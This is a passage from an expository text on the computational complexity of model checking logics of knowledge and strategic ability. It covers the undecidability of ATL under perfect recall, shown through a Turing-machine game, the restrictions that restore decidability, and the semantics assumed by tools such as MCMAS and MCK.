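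The no-learning condition removes the difficulty for agents with clocks, because what they consider possible then depends only on where play started and how long it has lasted. An algorithm can keep one set for each starting state, containing the states that play could have reached from there by now, instead of a set for each agent. All the agents can share these sets, which are enough to check common knowledge and knowledge operators nested to any depth. This argument fails for agents without clocks, and nobody knows whether checking common knowledge is decidable for them.

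### When nesting costs much less

In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio study how to check whether formulas about knowledge and the past are true after every history. A formula is *positive* if negation applies only to atoms and the agents' operators all have the form K_a. Checking a positive formula takes time polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the operators are nested, but exponential in the length of the formula.

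Refuting K_a K_b p requires three histories: the actual one, a second that a cannot distinguish from it, and a third that b cannot distinguish from the second and after which p is false. A computer can search for all three together, one step at a time. In a system with 100 states, there are at most 100³, or one million, combinations of current states. Each additional knowledge operator adds another history, but the search does not have to track sets of states.

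A *negative* formula uses "a considers it possible that" in place of K_a, again with negation only on atoms. To show that such a formula is true after every history, the computer has to rule out any history for which no suitable group of histories exists, and that takes a powerset construction. A single construction is enough, so the time is exponential in the size of the system however deeply the operators are nested.

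In Cohen and Lomuscio's example, a sender passes a bit to a receiver over a channel that delivers it either at once or a day late. Once the receiver has held the bit for n days, the formula (K_b K_a)ⁿ(b holds the bit) is true, where b is the receiver and a the sender. Checking this formula with earlier methods took time that grew as a tower of 2n exponentials in N, the number of states, while Cohen and Lomuscio's method takes time N⁶⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.

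This is compatible with the lower bound from the tiling puzzle, whose formulas are neither positive nor negative because they put one agent's knowledge in the "if" part of a condition inside another's. For such mixed formulas, Cohen and Lomuscio's bound adds an exponential each time a negation separates one layer of knowledge from the next. A specification that requires only that agents know things, such as the preconditions for acting in a fixed order, may therefore take far less computation to check than its nesting depth suggests.

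### Why ability with perfect recall is undecidable

So far the system's possible histories have been fixed, but checking an ability formula also requires finding a strategy. This is manageable for memoryless agents, because a finite game has only finitely many memoryless strategies. The usual method, as Galimullin and colleagues describe it, starts with the innermost ability operators. For each one, the algorithm guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the transitions that the strategy rules out, and checks the remaining paths. The problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, the same complexity class as for Liu and Wang's logic of know-how.

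Agents have infinitely many strategies under perfect recall. When Alur and colleagues introduced ATL, they reported that model checking is undecidable with imperfect information and perfect recall, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. No proof appeared in print for years. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* by making agents simulate a Turing machine.

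A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves left or right along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one cell at a time according to a finite table of rules. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. For any Turing machine, Dima and Ţiplea construct a three-agent game in which ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could check this one formula in all games would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

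No single play of the game contains the whole tape. Agent 3's choices determine which cell a play represents, or which separator between two cells. The tape consists of all the plays that are possible at a given time, placed side by side. Agents 1 and 2 have to choose actions in each of these plays, and the limits on what they can observe force them to make the plays fit together:

- Agent 1 cannot distinguish the history for a cell from the history for the separator on its right.
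- Agent 2 cannot distinguish the history for a separator from the history for the cell on *its* right.

Suppose the head is at a cell containing the symbol x, the next cell contains y, and the rules tell the machine to write z, change from state q to state q' and move right. The game carries this out in two steps:

| | Cell with the head | Separator | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | x, head in state q | Empty | y |
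| After one step of play | z | Head passing right in state q' | y |
| After two steps of play | z | Empty | y, head in state q' |

In the first step, agent 1 can keep "ok" true in the left-hand cell's history only by taking the action that stands for this rule. Agent 1's strategy is uniform, so it takes the same action in the separator's history, and the separator now records the move. In the second step, agent 2 must take the corresponding action at the separator. Agent 2 therefore takes the same action in the next cell's history, which places the head there. For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles.

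If the machine halts, no action keeps "ok" true in the history for the cell with the head. If it never halts, agents 1 and 2 can succeed by working out the machine's computation for themselves and acting accordingly. Dima and Ţiplea point out that these strategies are easy to compute in principle, and conclude that the undecidability comes from the way the two agents' indistinguishability relations interlock. The proof uses objective ability, but they note that the construction also works for subjective ability.

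The simulation would fail with only one of these agents. Agent 1 links each cell only to the separator on its right, so a move could never reach the next cell. Agent 2's links connect these pairs, so the two relations together form a chain along the entire tape. Common knowledge depends on the same kind of chain. The powerset construction still works for a single agent playing against an opponent. John Reif used it in 1984 to turn two-player games with imperfect information into games with perfect information.

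### Restrictions that make ability decidable

Long chains of links cause the undecidability, so one can restore decidability by breaking them. There are several ways to do this, each suited to a different kind of system.

**Hierarchical information.** Sometimes the agents can be ordered so that each observes at least as much as the one before. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) uses the fact that it is then decidable whether a given group can win. If agent 2 observes everything that agent 1 observes, any two histories that agent 2 cannot distinguish also look alike to agent 1. Any two histories connected by a chain of both agents' links are therefore also connected by a single link of agent 1's. The Turing machine game is not hierarchical, because each of the two agents can distinguish histories that the other cannot.

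If the goal mentions knowledge, the decidability of finding a joint strategy depends on whether agents take account of one another's strategies. Maubert and Murano report that the problem is undecidable on the informed reading, where agents do so, even for hierarchical systems. They prove that it is decidable on the uninformed reading, where agents do not, extending a result that Puchala had sketched.

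On the uninformed reading, the truth of K_a φ after a history does not depend on the strategies one is looking for, provided φ does not refer to them, so one can evaluate such formulas first and treat them as atoms during the search. On the informed reading, each candidate strategy affects which histories the agents can rule out, and therefore whether the goal has been met.

The problem is decidable, but the procedure that Maubert and Murano use is non-elementary. The hierarchy condition is also stricter when agents remember their own actions, because better-informed players must then observe all the actions of less informed ones.

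In the logic of Dima and colleagues, a supervisor directs each group, so its members pool their knowledge and act as a single player with imperfect information. There is then only one indistinguishability relation and no chain. In the Turing machine game, agents 1 and 2 could together distinguish every cell from its neighbours. They could keep "ok" true without passing the head along, so the outcome would not depend on whether the machine halts.

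The model checker applies a powerset construction to the group's combined observations and then searches for a strategy for the supervisor. It must also record when the goal was reached on each path, because the group may be unable to tell. This restriction is realistic only if the members can communicate throughout play.

Suppose all actions are public, so every agent sees them, and the actions determine the next state. If an agent cannot distinguish two histories that start in the same state, the histories contain the same actions and are therefore identical. So agents can be uncertain only about the initial state. A card game is an example if the deal is the only hidden event.

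*Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* requires less. In its systems, anything that an outsider reveals to one member of a group A becomes visible to all members, though they may start with different private information. Suppose two histories start in the same state and result from the same joint strategy for A. If a chain of the members' indistinguishability links connects these histories, the members cannot tell them apart even by pooling their observations. A finite construction is therefore possible here too. The result covers formulas about the abilities of A and its subgroups.

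One such system models a fraud in which a dishonest device helps an accomplice pass a check on how close the device is. The two share what they learn, so the broadcast condition is natural there. It would not suit a team whose members receive separate private messages during play.

### What the tools assume

MCMAS and MCK are model checkers for logics of knowledge and time. Bozzelli and colleagues report that MCMAS implements the memoryless semantics, while MCK also supports agents with a clock and agents with perfect recall, with or without a clock. MCMAS can also check ATL, and its extension MCMAS-SLK can check Strategy Logic with knowledge. Both assume memoryless strategies.

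The choice between perfect recall and memoryless semantics affects the answer as well as the running time. Under memoryless semantics, the guesser in the shell game cannot guarantee a win unless the modeller has built the guesser's memory into the states.

Even memoryless checking can take a lot of computation in practice, because users of these tools usually describe a system with variables and rules rather than listing its states one by one. Just 30 yes-or-no variables can describe more than a billion states. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, measure the complexity of checking relative to the length of such a description.

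For ATL with memoryless strategies and objective ability, the problem is complete for P^NEXP. This class contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions in NEXP, where checking a guessed solution may take exponential time. The result corrects an earlier claim that the problem was complete for NEXP. For subjective ability, the complexity is the same even if formulas refer only one step ahead.
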